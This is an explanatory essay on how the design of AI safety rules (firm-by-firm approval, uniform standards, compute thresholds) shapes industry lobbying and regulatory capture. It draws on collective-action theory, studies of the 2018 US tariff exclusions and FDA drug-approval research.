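# Which AI Safety Rules Invite Lobbying and Capture: Firm-by-Firm Approval, Uniform Standards and Compute Thresholds

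## Who lobbies, and why the design of a rule matters

An AI safety rule is a legal requirement meant to reduce the harm AI systems can do. It may require a developer to test a system for dangerous abilities, protect it from theft, report accidents, or delay a release until a public body agrees. These rules take companies' money and time, so companies lobby, paying staff, consultants, trade associations and sometimes election campaigns to change what legislators and regulators decide. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is made or enforced to serve a regulated industry or firm instead of the public. Economists and political scientists have studied both for more than half a century, mostly in trade, transport, energy and pollution control, and much of their work is relevant to the form of a rule as well as its strictness. Two rules that require the same precautions but differ in form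 can attract quite different lobbyists, with different requests.

AI policy uses three main designs. A firm-specific decision is an official ruling on one named company or product, such as a licence, an approval, a waiver or a restriction. A government office that had to approve every new model before release would be making firm-specific decisions. A uniform standard is a general requirement that binds every company in a class in the same way, such as a law requiring every developer of a general-purpose chatbot to publish its safety tests. A compute threshold limits a rule to models whose training took more than a stated number of calculations, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). For example, a legislature might require a safety plan only from developers whose models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Legislators use such thresholds to cover frontier models,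 the general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, without naming the companies that make them. A threshold can also be combined with the other designs to determine who needs a licence or who must meet a standard.

### Group size and the price of acting

The usual starting point is *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the American economist Mancur Olson. Olson noticed that when a group wins a favourable policy, the members who did nothing gain as much as those who worked for it, so each has a reason to free ride, or leave the work to others. In a small group, one member may have enough at stake to act alone, and the others can at least see who is shirking. Large groups lack both advantages, and Olson expected them to organise only where they could compel membership or offer members a separate benefit that outsiders could not get. This reasoning underlies the distinction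 between a concentrated cost or benefit, which falls on a few parties with enough at stake to act, and a diffuse one, which is shared by so many people that few find it worth acting on.

For a single firm the decision comes down to one inequality. Lobbying pays when

stake × change in the odds > cost of the effort

where the stake is the difference to the firm between winning and losing, and the change in the odds is how far the effort raises its chance of winning.

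Suppose a lobbying effort costs $1 million and raises the chance of defeating a rule by 2 percentage points, and the rule would cost an industry $500 million. If 100 firms share that cost equally, each has $5 million at stake and an expected gain of $0.1 million from the effort. No firm will spend $1 million for that, although the effort would be worth $10 million to the industry as a whole. If five firms share the cost, each has $100 million at stake and an expected gain of $2 million, so each has reason to lobby. Each would still prefer that a rival paid, because it would then get the $2 million gain without spending anything. The break-even stake is $50 million, so with equal shares no firm lobbies if the industry has ten or more. Shares are seldom equal, though. If one of the 100 firms bore $200 million of the cost, it would lobby on its own and the other 99 would ride free, a pattern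 that Olson also described.

The hundred firms could pool their money in a trade association, but one that large is hard to keep together. If each put in $10,000, each could expect $100,000 in return. Suppose, though, that the effect on the odds is proportional to the money spent. A firm that withholds its $10,000 then loses only a hundredth of its expected gain, or $1,000, and comes out $9,000 ahead. In an industry of five firms, each would contribute $200,000 and would lose $400,000 in expected gain by withholding it, so none has a reason to leave. The public that a safety rule protects is in a far worse position than either industry. If the rule were worth $500 million to 250 million people, each person would have $2 at stake and could expect four cents from the same effort.

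A firm-specific decision removes the sharing problem. If approval of one product is worth $300 million to its maker, the $1 million effort brings an expected gain of $6 million, and the maker needs no allies. A rival that would gain $100 million from a refusal can also expect $2 million from lobbying against the application, so officials should expect to hear from both firms, and again when the next product comes up.

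Frontier AI is close to the five-firm case. R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours private governance over public regulation of AI, cites research in which leadership at the technological frontier has alternated among five or six companies, with another ten close behind. On the figures above, six firms sharing a $500 million burden would each expect to gain about $1.7 million from lobbying and so have a reason to lobby. If all sixteen firms shared the burden, each would expect to gain about $0.6 million and would have no reason to lobby until the burden passed $800 million, which a rule delaying major releases could plausibly reach. A rule can therefore apply to every frontier developer in identical words and still concentrate its costs enough to give each firm a reason to lobby.

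The design of a rule changes what a firm can gain by lobbying. A firm that gets a uniform standard softened helps its competitors equally, whereas a licence or waiver benefits only the firm that holds it. The exception is a carve-out, which exempts a named or described group and so lets a firm seek private relief within a general rule.

A compute threshold has a mixed effect on the incentive to lobby. It spares small developers but leaves the burden on the few firms above it, each of which has more reason to fight the rule. Firms can also lobby over where the threshold is set. A firm just above it gains if it is raised, while a much larger firm may want it low enough to cover its rivals.

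The inequality is useful for predicting where pressure is likely, but not for predicting what any one company will say. Nobody can measure the 2 points in advance, and companies weigh more than money, including the convictions some executives and employees hold about safety or regulation.

### Alone or through an association

*Competition and Political Organization* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2012) measures how much US lobbying money comes from individual firms and how much from trade associations. It uses the reports that lobbyists must file under a 1995 disclosure law, which give the client, the sum and the issue. The paper covers 1999 to 2001 and matches almost all of some 3,500 clients to an industry. Across about 300 manufacturing sectors, individual firms accounted for an average of 67 per cent of the money, but few sectors were near that average. In roughly half of them, individual firms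 did more than nine-tenths of the lobbying, and in another 15 to 20 per cent, associations did more than nine-tenths.

Bombardini and Trebbi found that crowded, competitive sectors lobbied more through associations, while sectors with a few dominant firms and distinctive products lobbied more individually. This runs against Olson's argument, which suggests that firms in competitive sectors should find it hardest to combine. Where customers could not easily substitute one product for another, the share of individual lobbying was 18 to 27 points higher in the underlying statistical estimate, and 4 to 6 points higher after allowing for the many sectors that lobby in only one way. The link with concentration was less firm. It was clear on its own but weaker when they included all the measures together.

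Their explanation starts from a firm that can lobby for a tariff on its own product or on the whole sector's products. A tariff on its own product raises its price, and if customers regard a domestic competitor's version as just as good, they switch to it. That firm does better when every price rises at once, which is what an association asks for. Free riding makes the association in the model spend too little, but above a certain degree of substitutability the joint tariff is still better for the firm. In an earlier version of the work, they also found that sectors that lobbied through associations obtained more protection, but they left open why.

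This evidence covers tariffs in manufacturing and shows correlations across sectors, though Bombardini and Trebbi think the idea extends further. For frontier AI, the two market traits point in opposite directions. The field has few leading firms, which is associated with lobbying alone. But the R Street Institute estimates that quality-adjusted prices of generative models have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023, a sign that customers can switch, which is associated with lobbying together. I expect the design of the rule to decide whether firms lobby alone or together, because it determines which favours they can seek.

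Firms can seek product-specific favours under a regime of licences and waivers, but under a uniform standard they can seek only favours that the whole class shares. Bombardini and Trebbi cite survey evidence that firms lobby together mostly on general laws.

Later work suggests that market leaders are not the only firms with strong reasons to lobby. Bombardini, Cutinelli-Rendina and Trebbi found in *Lobbying Behind the Frontier* that US firms spent more on lobbying when competition from Chinese imports increased, particularly firms behind the technological frontier. Less productive firms have more to gain from lobbying relative to innovation. If the same holds in AI, second-tier developers may lobby as hard as the leaders.

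### Why an industry may want rules

Firms sometimes ask for rules as well as try to escape them, and the distribution of costs and benefits helps explain when. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the American political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits are each concentrated or diffuse.

| Costs | Benefits | Wilson's term | Who organises |
|---|---|---|---|
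| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian politics | Few groups; parties and public opinion matter most |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group politics | Both sides |
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Client politics | The beneficiaries |
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Entrepreneurial politics | Those who would pay |

A rule that protects the public at the expense of a few AI developers falls under what Wilson calls entrepreneurial politics. The entrepreneur is the legislator, official or campaigner who has to make the rule a public cause, often after a scandal or disaster, because the people it benefits will not organise themselves. A licence that one firm seeks and its rival opposes falls under interest-group politics. A rule that mainly keeps newcomers out, while customers each pay slightly more, falls under client politics. A single statute can contain all three kinds of rule, and the same company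 can be on different sides of different clauses.

George Stigler, a University of Chicago economist, wrote about client politics. His 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation* argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the Chicago centre named after Stigler, traces part of this reasoning to Olson's argument that compact groups of producers solve their collective-action problem while consumers remain ignorant and unorganised.

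Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Entry control mattered most, as the oil import quotas of the day showed. By Stigler's figures, the quotas cost American consumers $5 billion a year, while $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. But refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer it attracted. In other industries, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and federal deposit insurers had cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60 per cent.

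Stigler did not think industries get everything they want. He argued that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. For example, the smallest refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 per cent. He also noted that procedures cause delay and that influential outsiders gain a say. Even so, many later readers found his central claim too strong. Fifty years later, a ProMarket contributor put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

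James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock offered a more exact mechanism in 1975, when they asked why governments so often limit pollution directly although most economists recommend taxes. The economist Gary Yohe summarized their answer as being that regulated firms prefer limits on quantity and have the means to press that preference on politicians. Yohe also thought economists' preference for taxes was not entirely well founded.

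*The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy* (Keohane, Revesz and Stavins, 1997) models many identical firms that compete until price equals average cost and nobody earns more than a normal return. The government then caps each firm's pollution, and firms can comply only by producing less. Total output falls, so the price rises. As an invented example, suppose each firm made ten units at an average cost of $10 and sold them at $10 each. Under the cap it makes nine, its average cost rises to $10.20, and the market price rises to $11. Each firm now earns an extra 80 cents a unit, so it prefers the cap to no rule at all. A pollution tax would bring no such gain, since firms would pay for something that used to be free. The gain from the cap lasts only until enough new firms enter to push the price back down, which is why existing firms value standards that are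 stricter for newcomers.

There is less evidence than theory. Keohane and colleagues found almost no direct tests of what firms lobby for, and studies of profits conflicted. One found that cotton producers gained market value when the US government announced limits on cotton dust, but a more comprehensive study reached the opposite conclusion. The evidence is more persuasive where compliance costs differ between firms. Operators of large refineries, who could remove lead from petrol cheaply, supported a tradeable permit programme for removing it, while small refiners fought the programme in court. DuPont and Imperial Chemical Industries backed a ban on chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, largely because they were best placed to make substitutes. However, legislators with a paper producer in their district voted against water pollution controls whether or not the producer stood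 to gain on its competitors.

Buchanan and Tullock's price effect applies only loosely to AI, because a duty to test a model does not by itself reduce the supply of AI services. Uneven compliance costs are a better fit. A testing programme that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue and 20 per cent at one with $50 million. A uniform standard with such fixed costs can protect large developers from smaller competitors. A compute threshold removes much of that protection, but it brings the concentrated opposition already described.

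Bruce Yandle argued that firms that benefit from a regulation can have allies who support it on moral grounds. As a government economist from 1976, Yandle reviewed proposed regulations and expected industry to welcome the cutting of costly ones, but some industry representatives were afraid that it would succeed. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained this with the laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support them on moral grounds, bootleggers support them because illegal sales go up, and the Baptists' reasons are the ones politicians can repeat in public. Yandle thought regulators also had their own reasons to like simple, uniform rules, which leave fewer decisions to get wrong and are easier to enforce. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude".

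The R Street Institute applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI. In its account, the Baptists are sincere safety advocates, and the bootleggers are established developers that face fierce competition and could use demanding rules to raise their rivals' costs. These developers have already paid the fixed cost of organising politically, while entrepreneurs who have yet to enter the market have no lobbyists. A study the institute cites adds that companies know far more about their systems than officials do. The incentive is real, but the institute offers little evidence that any particular developer has acted on it, and it allows that companies may share the advocates' concerns. Companies that believe in a rule and companies that profit from it will give the same testimony, so industry support cannot show whether the rule is good.

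### Capture and politicisation

Telling these cases apart requires a definition of capture, which Stigler's article doesn't offer. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". A review for Brookings' *What is regulatory capture?* calls capture "a rather undisciplined political idea".

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, tried to make the definition of capture stricter. They define capture as an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directing regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. By their standard, anyone who alleges capture should state what the public interest required, in terms that others could refute, and show that policy moved away from it. They should also show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively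 enough to have caused an appreciable part of the move. An industry that merely profits from a rule has not captured it. Carpenter has also shown, in a mathematical model of product approval, that protection for established firms can arise without capture.

Carpenter and Moss accept that this demanding standard will miss some cases. They illustrate the need for it with an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and future attorney general, advised a railway president to leave the new railway commission alone because it would come to see things the railways' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it is only a prediction by one man with a stake in the outcome. Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or with a wholly new regime, from weak capture, which reduces the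 benefits of regulation without cancelling them. The distinction matters in arguments over AI bills, where a risk of capture can look like reason enough to have no rule.

Capture can either strengthen or weaken regulation. Entry-barrier capture keeps or adds rules because they shut out competitors, as in Stigler's classic example of airlines. Corrosive capture, which Carpenter and Moss distinguish from the anticompetitive kind, weakens, delays or removes rules. Deregulation may fix entry-barrier capture, but it would complete corrosive capture. A uniform standard with high fixed costs invites entry-barrier capture, while a compute threshold that puts all the compliance costs on a few large firms is more likely to lead to corrosive capture.

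In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues that legislators should mostly leave AI to general law on fraud, contract and injury, because rules for a specific technology have concentrated benefits and diffuse costs that favour incumbents. General law gives people and firms across the whole economy a stake in its content. But a handful of AI developers would still have a concentrated interest in how courts and legislatures applied it to them, and in any exemption from it.

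Dickinson also worries about selective enforcement, which can lead to politicisation, where officials use a regulatory decision to reward or punish a firm for reasons unrelated to the rule's purpose. The definition of capture excludes this problem because the official takes the initiative, so the industry intent that Carpenter and Moss require may be absent. Firm-specific decisions are the most exposed, because an official can hold up one company's licence without affecting any other and can give a technical reason for doing so. An official who used a uniform standard to hurt that company would have to hurt its competitors too. A company that depends on firm-specific decisions has reason to court the official's goodwill even when its application is sound, and outsiders may be unable to tell from the resulting approval whether the company pressed for a favour or the official demanded one.

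## Tariff exclusions: thousands of decisions on single firms

Starting in 2018, President Trump's administration put tariffs on steel, aluminium and most Chinese goods imported into the United States, and let companies apply for relief. Almost every decision covered one company's request for one product. A single decision seldom shows whether an official favoured a company, but thousands of similar decisions can show a pattern. Because the government published the requests and outcomes, researchers could compare them with each company's political spending.

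### Two ways to ask for relief

The tariffs rested on two laws. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. Trump used it in March 2018 to put 25 per cent on many steel products and 10 per cent on aluminium. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade official, retaliate against unfair foreign practices. From July 2018 that office used it to tax four successive lists of Chinese goods. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its counts of the requests for relief in *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2020) and *U.S.-China Trade* (2021).

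| | Steel and aluminium (Section 232) | Chinese goods (Section 301) |
|---|---|---|
| Who applied | US companies that used the metal | Importers, industry associations and other US parties |
| Who could object | US metal producers | Any interested party |
| Who decided | Commerce Department | US Trade Representative |
| Who got the relief | The applicant | Any importer of the product |
| Requests | About 106,000 by November 2019 | About 53,000 from 2018 to 2020 |
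| Result | About two-thirds approved | 87 per cent denied |

At Commerce, an applicant had to show that US producers did not make enough of the metal or that its quality was too low. The rules also allowed exclusions on national security grounds, but Commerce had granted none of these by late 2019. If a US producer objected, the applicant could rebut the objection and the producer could reply. Trade staff then made a recommendation to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which made the decision. The bureau also licenses exports of AI chips.

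The Trade Representative's office weighed five factors: whether the product came only from China, whether the tariff would cause severe economic harm, whether the product mattered to Chinese industrial programmes, whether an exclusion would undermine the tariffs' purpose, and whether customs officers could apply the exclusion. No factor was decisive, and the office never defined severe harm. First-level reviewers spent only 10 to 15 minutes on each request, and one company sent more than 10,000. A single memorandum recommended 4,416 denials. The denial rate rose from 66 per cent on the first two lists to 95 per cent on the last two.

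The available evidence suggests that political money mattered more for Section 301 exclusions than in the steel and aluminium cases. Incentives alone would suggest the opposite, because a company could win steel or aluminium relief that its competitors lacked, while a Section 301 exclusion helped every importer of the same product. However, staff usually wrote the Section 301 product descriptions so narrowly that an exclusion may have suited few companies.

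### Donations and approval rates

*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 7,015 of 52,747 Section 301 applications, keeping those that came from publicly traded companies or their subsidiaries and had complete data. The Trade Representative approved 1,022 of the 7,015, or 14.6 per cent.

The study measured each company's lobbying spending in the 2016 election cycle and its political action committee's donations to candidates. A company runs this committee, but its managers, employees and shareholders fund it. The study divided both amounts by the company's assets because large companies tend to spend more on politics. The tariffs came two years later and surprised investors, so companies are unlikely to have spent the money to win exclusions.

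Their statistical model estimated how each kind of spending changed the chance of approval among companies of similar size, profitability and investment, adjusting for industry, product category and tariff list. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely companies differ) in donations to Republicans, who held the White House, was associated with a 3.94-percentage-point higher chance of approval, or about a quarter more than the average applicant's chance. The same increase in donations to Democrats was associated with a 3.40-point lower chance, and in lobbying with a 2.15-point higher chance. For a company with $10 billion in assets, one standard deviation is about $60,000 in donations to Republicans, $18,000 in donations to Democrats and $100,000 in lobbying.

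These effects partly cancel out. Fotak and colleagues estimate that officials would have approved 928 requests without political spending, 94 fewer than they did. That difference is net of the requests that failed because the applicant had backed the other party. They believe they are the first to document politicians punishing companies for donating to opponents. This looks more like politicisation than capture, since an industry doesn't gain when officials punish some of its members.

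Over the five days around the announcement of its approval, an approved company's shares rose about half a per cent more than market movements would predict, a gain of $51 million for the median company. At that value, a 2.15-point higher chance of approval is worth about $1.1 million on one request, far more than the $100,000 of extra lobbying. The average applicant filed about 19 requests. The lobbying condition set out earlier is therefore easily met, provided the lobbying caused the improvement.

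Investors seem to have known which companies were likely to win approval. Among approved companies that made donations, those that favoured Republicans least gained 2.2 per cent, while the others had no clear gain. But these groups contained only 85 and 169 approvals, and the same test on rejected requests was inconclusive.

Some of the paper's larger numbers are less reliable. It puts the total gain in market value at about $57 billion, although 1,022 approvals at $51 million each come to $52 billion. Both figures are well above the $14 billion in tariffs that GAO estimated exclusions had saved all importers by the end of 2020. The total may include the same rise in a share price several times, because the Trade Representative announced approvals in batches.

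The paper also reports that officials almost never approved products on a list of Chinese industrial priorities. But in its own summary figures, listed products made up 62 per cent of approved requests and 35 per cent of rejected ones, so either the claim or the figures must be wrong or mislabelled. The donation results do not depend on whether a product was listed, since they also appear in a version of the model without that variable.

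### Better connections or better applications

A company that spends money on politics can also afford trade lawyers who know what reviewers look for. Its lobbyists may give officials accurate information that other applicants fail to supply. *Protection for Free?* (Ludema, Mayda and Mishra, 2013) models an older system in which Congress suspended tariffs by passing bills, and treats lobbying partly as a way to pass on information. If lobbying and legal help worked this way in the exclusion process, connected companies won because they had better cases or presented them better.

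The finding on Democrats is the hardest to explain by better applications. A company that gives to Democrats can presumably hire good lawyers too, so if donations were only a sign of a well-prepared applicant, donations to either party should be associated with more approvals. The donation results also held up in every check for whether the administration was protecting Republican states, favoured industries or large employers. The lobbying result lost statistical significance in several of these checks, so better applications could most easily explain that result.

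The internet appendix to *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (2024) makes a closer comparison, using 1,836 requests in which different companies asked about the same ten-digit customs code and received different answers. Donations to Democrats were still associated with a clearly lower chance of approval. The advantage from Republican donations was weaker and significant only at the 10 per cent level, a loose standard. The requests were not identical, because one code can cover several products.

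The model includes some of the official criteria, such as whether the applicant reported a substitute from outside China, but it has no direct measure of how well a company argued its case. GAO found that the main reason for denial was failure to show severe economic harm, which applicants had to prove with their own figures. The study uses a rough proxy, whether the product was a finished good or a component. The data are therefore too limited to show whether connected companies documented their losses better.

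Donations were not randomly assigned either, and the study has no evidence of what any official knew or intended. It shows that approvals followed party lines in a way the official criteria do not explain. It covers only publicly traded companies and one administration. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the authors said they were still obtaining data on the few exemptions processed under President Biden. They claim more broadly that federal institutions do not prevent an administration from granting exemptions along party lines.

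Fotak and colleagues also applied a similar model to 14,671 steel and aluminium requests and found no link between an applicant's political spending and its success. Success depended instead on whether US producers objected and whether they made the product. They credit the stronger oversight at Commerce, which had an inspector general and a public comment process. The comparison is imperfect because Commerce used different criteria and approved 89 per cent of these requests, which left donations little room to matter. The test also covered only applicants' political spending, although objectors had as much reason to seek influence.

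### Contacts off the record

The Commerce Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found signs that objectors had tried to influence decisions. For *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019), auditors examined more than 100 meetings and telephone calls between officials and interested parties, none of which had an official record of what the participants discussed. The rules allowed no appeals, yet officials had reconsidered several approvals at an objector's request, although the auditors had no evidence that they reversed any. Officials had also changed a criterion for screening applications within days of hearing from an objector, and the auditors found no sign that applicants knew of the change.

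Jackie Walorski, a Republican congresswoman from Indiana, said the findings confirmed "a thumb on the scale favoring objectors" (MLex, *Metal tariff exclusion report 'extremely troubling,' House Republican says*, 2019). If she was right, influence in the steel programme came from domestic producers, and a study of applicants' donations would miss it.

*Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021), by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, examined 115 requests that had drawn objections. In 47, staff recommended denial although the objector's information was missing or incomplete. In 67, staff did not document how they decided that US supply was sufficient. One company seeking an exclusion for tinplate, the steel used in food cans, said it paid more than $40 million in tariffs after its request was denied while it was still testing whether the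 objector's product was good enough.

The two Commerce agencies replied that the sample was small and dated, and that auditors had hand-picked 15 of the cases. Auditors chose the other 100 at random, however, and those showed slightly higher failure rates. The agencies also argued that no law required them to record every internal step before a decision. In November 2019, one of the two, the Bureau of Industry and Security, had already begun requiring its employees to log and publish their contacts about the merits of requests.

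GAO found similar gaps at the Trade Representative's office. In its letters to applicants, the office gave the main reason for a denial but no reason for an approval. In one of the 12 exclusion files GAO examined, a reviewer recommended denial, then the office's general counsel recommended approval and left the comment box empty. The office agreed to document its procedures. Poor records do not prove favouritism, but they make it hard for rejected applicants and honest officials to show whether politics decided a case.

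According to GAO, Commerce reduced the number of decisions in 2020 by creating general exclusions, so importers of the products covered no longer needed their own rulings. The individual system had also encouraged companies to ask for too much. GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2023) found that importers had used only a small proportion of the quantities Commerce approved.

### Political spending and nuclear inspections

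In *Flexing Muscle* (2005), the political scientists Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer argued that companies also use political spending to warn a regulator that they are willing to fight its decisions politically. In their model, large donors comply less than small donors, yet the regulator monitors them less because it expects more political resistance from them. The model also predicts that companies with publicly visible problems will cut their political spending.

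Gordon and Hafer tested this with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspections of 63 privately operated power plants and the political spending of the plants' parent companies. They found strong evidence for the first prediction and qualified support for the second. Like the tariff applicants, these companies chose how much to spend, so some other difference between the companies could explain part of the link. Unlike a tariff exclusion, the favour here was less scrutiny, which no company had to apply for. A safety standard can be the same for every plant and still depend on an official deciding how closely to inspect each one.

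### Exemptions since 2025

In February 2025 Trump ended the exclusion process for steel and aluminium. Commerce then set up a procedure for US producers to request that the tariffs be extended to more products, so the formal process now served the companies that had previously objected to exclusions. When Trump announced tariffs on most countries that April, the White House published a list of exempt products and added smartphones and computers days later. Other relief came through deals with single companies. Pfizer, for example, announced a three-year reprieve from drug tariffs in September 2025 after it agreed to lower some prices and invest in the United States. The Supreme Court struck down the country tariffs in February 2026, but its ruling did not cover tariffs imposed under Section 232.

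Connections may still have mattered. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in April 2025 that the exempt list included the plastic used for drinks bottles. The exemption helped Reyes Holdings, a Coca-Cola bottler. Its owners had given millions of dollars to Republican causes, and it had recently hired a lobbying firm close to the White House. ProPublica did not establish why the plastic was on the list.

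Officials kept the power to favour particular companies and products. It is much harder to measure whether approval again followed donations, because Fotak and colleagues needed rejected requests to compare with the approved ones. The 2018 programmes published both, but a list of exempt products or a deal with one company leaves no public record of who asked and was turned down.

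## Drug approval and the proposal for an FDA for AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends months reviewing a new drug, whereas tariff reviewers spent minutes on each request. FDA scientists use trials that the company had to run to the agency's standards. An approval is still a firm-specific decision, so companies have the usual reasons to lobby over it. Many people who propose licensing frontier AI have drug approval in mind.

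### The steps to approval

The FDA has had the power to keep new drugs off the market since 1938, and since 1962 companies have had to show that a drug is effective as well as safe. A company can argue its case at almost every stage of the approval process.

| Stage | What happens | Where the company can press its case |
|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | The company tests the drug on animals and asks to try it on people | Meetings with FDA staff about trial design |
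| Phase I | Small trials, usually on healthy volunteers, look for toxic effects | Talks on doses and on the next trials |
| Phases II and III | Larger trials on patients measure safety and benefit | Talks on what counts as success, such as a shrinking tumour instead of longer life |
| Application | The company submits its trial and manufacturing data | A request for priority review |
| Review | FDA staff check the data, aiming to finish in six months for priority drugs and ten for most others | Answers to questions, extra data, bargaining over the label |
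| Advisory committee | For some drugs, outside experts meet in public and give advice that does not bind the FDA | A presentation to the experts; patients may also testify |
| Decision | The FDA approves the drug or lists what is missing | A new submission with more data |
| Appeal | Senior officials reconsider; a formal hearing and the courts come last | An argument that the reviewers were wrong |

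In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires tests, then uses the results to decide whether a company may proceed. They point out that drug trials cost a company more than the approval decision does. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, so a company will soon need another approval. This gives it a reason to lobby, but also a reason to behave well in front of the FDA, because a reputation for careless trials would hurt its next application.

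### Why an honest regulator may favour big firms

Large, experienced drug companies get their products through the FDA faster. The economist Mary Olson found this for drugs approved from 1990 to 1992, and government auditors found in 1995 that companies with more submissions had shorter reviews. Stigler advised inferring a regulation's purpose from its effects, and by that method the FDA looks captured. Carpenter (2004) responded in *Protection without Capture* with a mathematical model in which big firms do better even though the regulator has no favourites.

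The regulator in the model wants to protect its reputation for keeping dangerous drugs off the market, but it also feels pressure from patients who want treatment. It knows how well each drug works. It has to learn how dangerous the drug is from trial results, which mix the true danger with chance. Approval is final, because withdrawing a harmful drug would not repair the regulator's reputation. Waiting brings more information and keeps patients waiting too. The regulator's best policy is to approve when

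estimated danger < δA − value of waiting for more information

where A is the political payoff from approval and δ is the rate at which the regulator discounts the future, which makes a one-off payoff comparable with harm that continues over time. As evidence accumulates, there is less to gain from waiting and the test becomes easier to pass. Some drugs never pass it.

Familiar firms benefit because each firm tends to make somewhat safer or more dangerous drugs, and the regulator learns about that tendency from the firm's earlier products. After t months of review, the regulator's uncertainty about a drug is

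1 ÷ (1/starting uncertainty + t/noise in the trials)

In an invented example, the noise is 8 and the drug itself contributes 1 to the starting uncertainty. An unknown firm adds 1, while in Carpenter's formula a firm with four approved drugs adds only 0.2. The starting uncertainty is therefore 2 for the unknown firm and 1.2 for the familiar one. Reducing it to 0.5 takes 12 months for the unknown firm and a little over nine for the familiar one. If approval comes early enough in the review, this head start can outweigh a worse-than-average safety record.

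Early entrants get a separate advantage. Carpenter assumes that patients stop lobbying once they have a treatment that works for them. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and each new drug cures 40 per cent of those still sick. The first drug cures 40,000 people, the second 24,000 and the third 14,400. Pressure on the regulator falls each time, most sharply after the first drug, so reviews get longer. A later drug must be enough of an improvement to overcome this. Large firms often enter new markets first, and they can also survive a delay that would bankrupt a start-up.

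The model assumes that firms submit products at a fixed rate instead of choosing when to apply, and that the regulator never forgets. Carpenter argues that the main results hold under more realistic assumptions, though a regulator that kept its first impression of a firm might not show the familiarity effect.

Since both theories predict that big firms do better, that fact alone cannot settle which is right. Carpenter proposes several tests:

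- If the regulator is learning, the advantage of size should shrink, perhaps to nothing, once researchers allow for how many products a firm has submitted before.
- A firm's safety record should affect its results, which capture theory gives no reason to expect.
- Early drugs should gain most where patients are well organised. Under capture, the organisation of producers should matter instead.

Olson's findings and later work support the familiarity effect. But a count of past submissions also reflects past dealings between a company and FDA staff, so cosy relations could produce the same pattern as learning. Evidence on patient organisation distinguishes the two theories better. In Carpenter's example, the FDA quickly approved the AIDS drug ddI after protesters swamped its headquarters. Patients angry about the price of another AIDS drug protested at the New York Stock Exchange instead.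 Learning by the regulator could not explain the tariff results, in which companies that had donated to Democrats did worse.

### Fees and deadlines

Since 1992 drug companies have paid much of the cost of the FDA's reviews through fees under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. The fees pay for extra reviewers, and the FDA commits to deciding 90 per cent of applications by a deadline. Congress has to renew the arrangement periodically, and the FDA would lose money and staff if it lapsed. Fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency expected to spend on new drug reviews in 2008. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

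The 1992 bargain served patient groups as well as the industry, since both wanted faster reviews. But the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that it risks giving companies leverage over the FDA, because the agency has to submit its budgets regularly to the companies that pay the fees. The institute is a research group that favours stronger regulation of technology companies.

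In March 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA found errors in their data, and Carpenter admitted omitting four or five warnings but accused the agency of missing others. In the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, 15 per cent of 88 near-deadline drugs later received a "black box" warning (the FDA's most serious label warning) or left the market, compared with 5 per cent of 226 other drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. That is about 13 drugs against 11, so a few disputed warnings matter.

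Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied the same question using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still under review was eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from 12 months to 10 in 1997, the peak moved too, which strongly suggests that the deadline caused it.

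The link between deadlines and drug safety is less certain. Among 337 drugs, those that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that rushed staff neglect the final work on labels and risk warnings. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the data still contained errors and that the analysis omitted obvious alternative explanations. After correcting both problems, they found no significant link. Both sides had a stake in the result, since Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA and Carpenter was defending his own finding.

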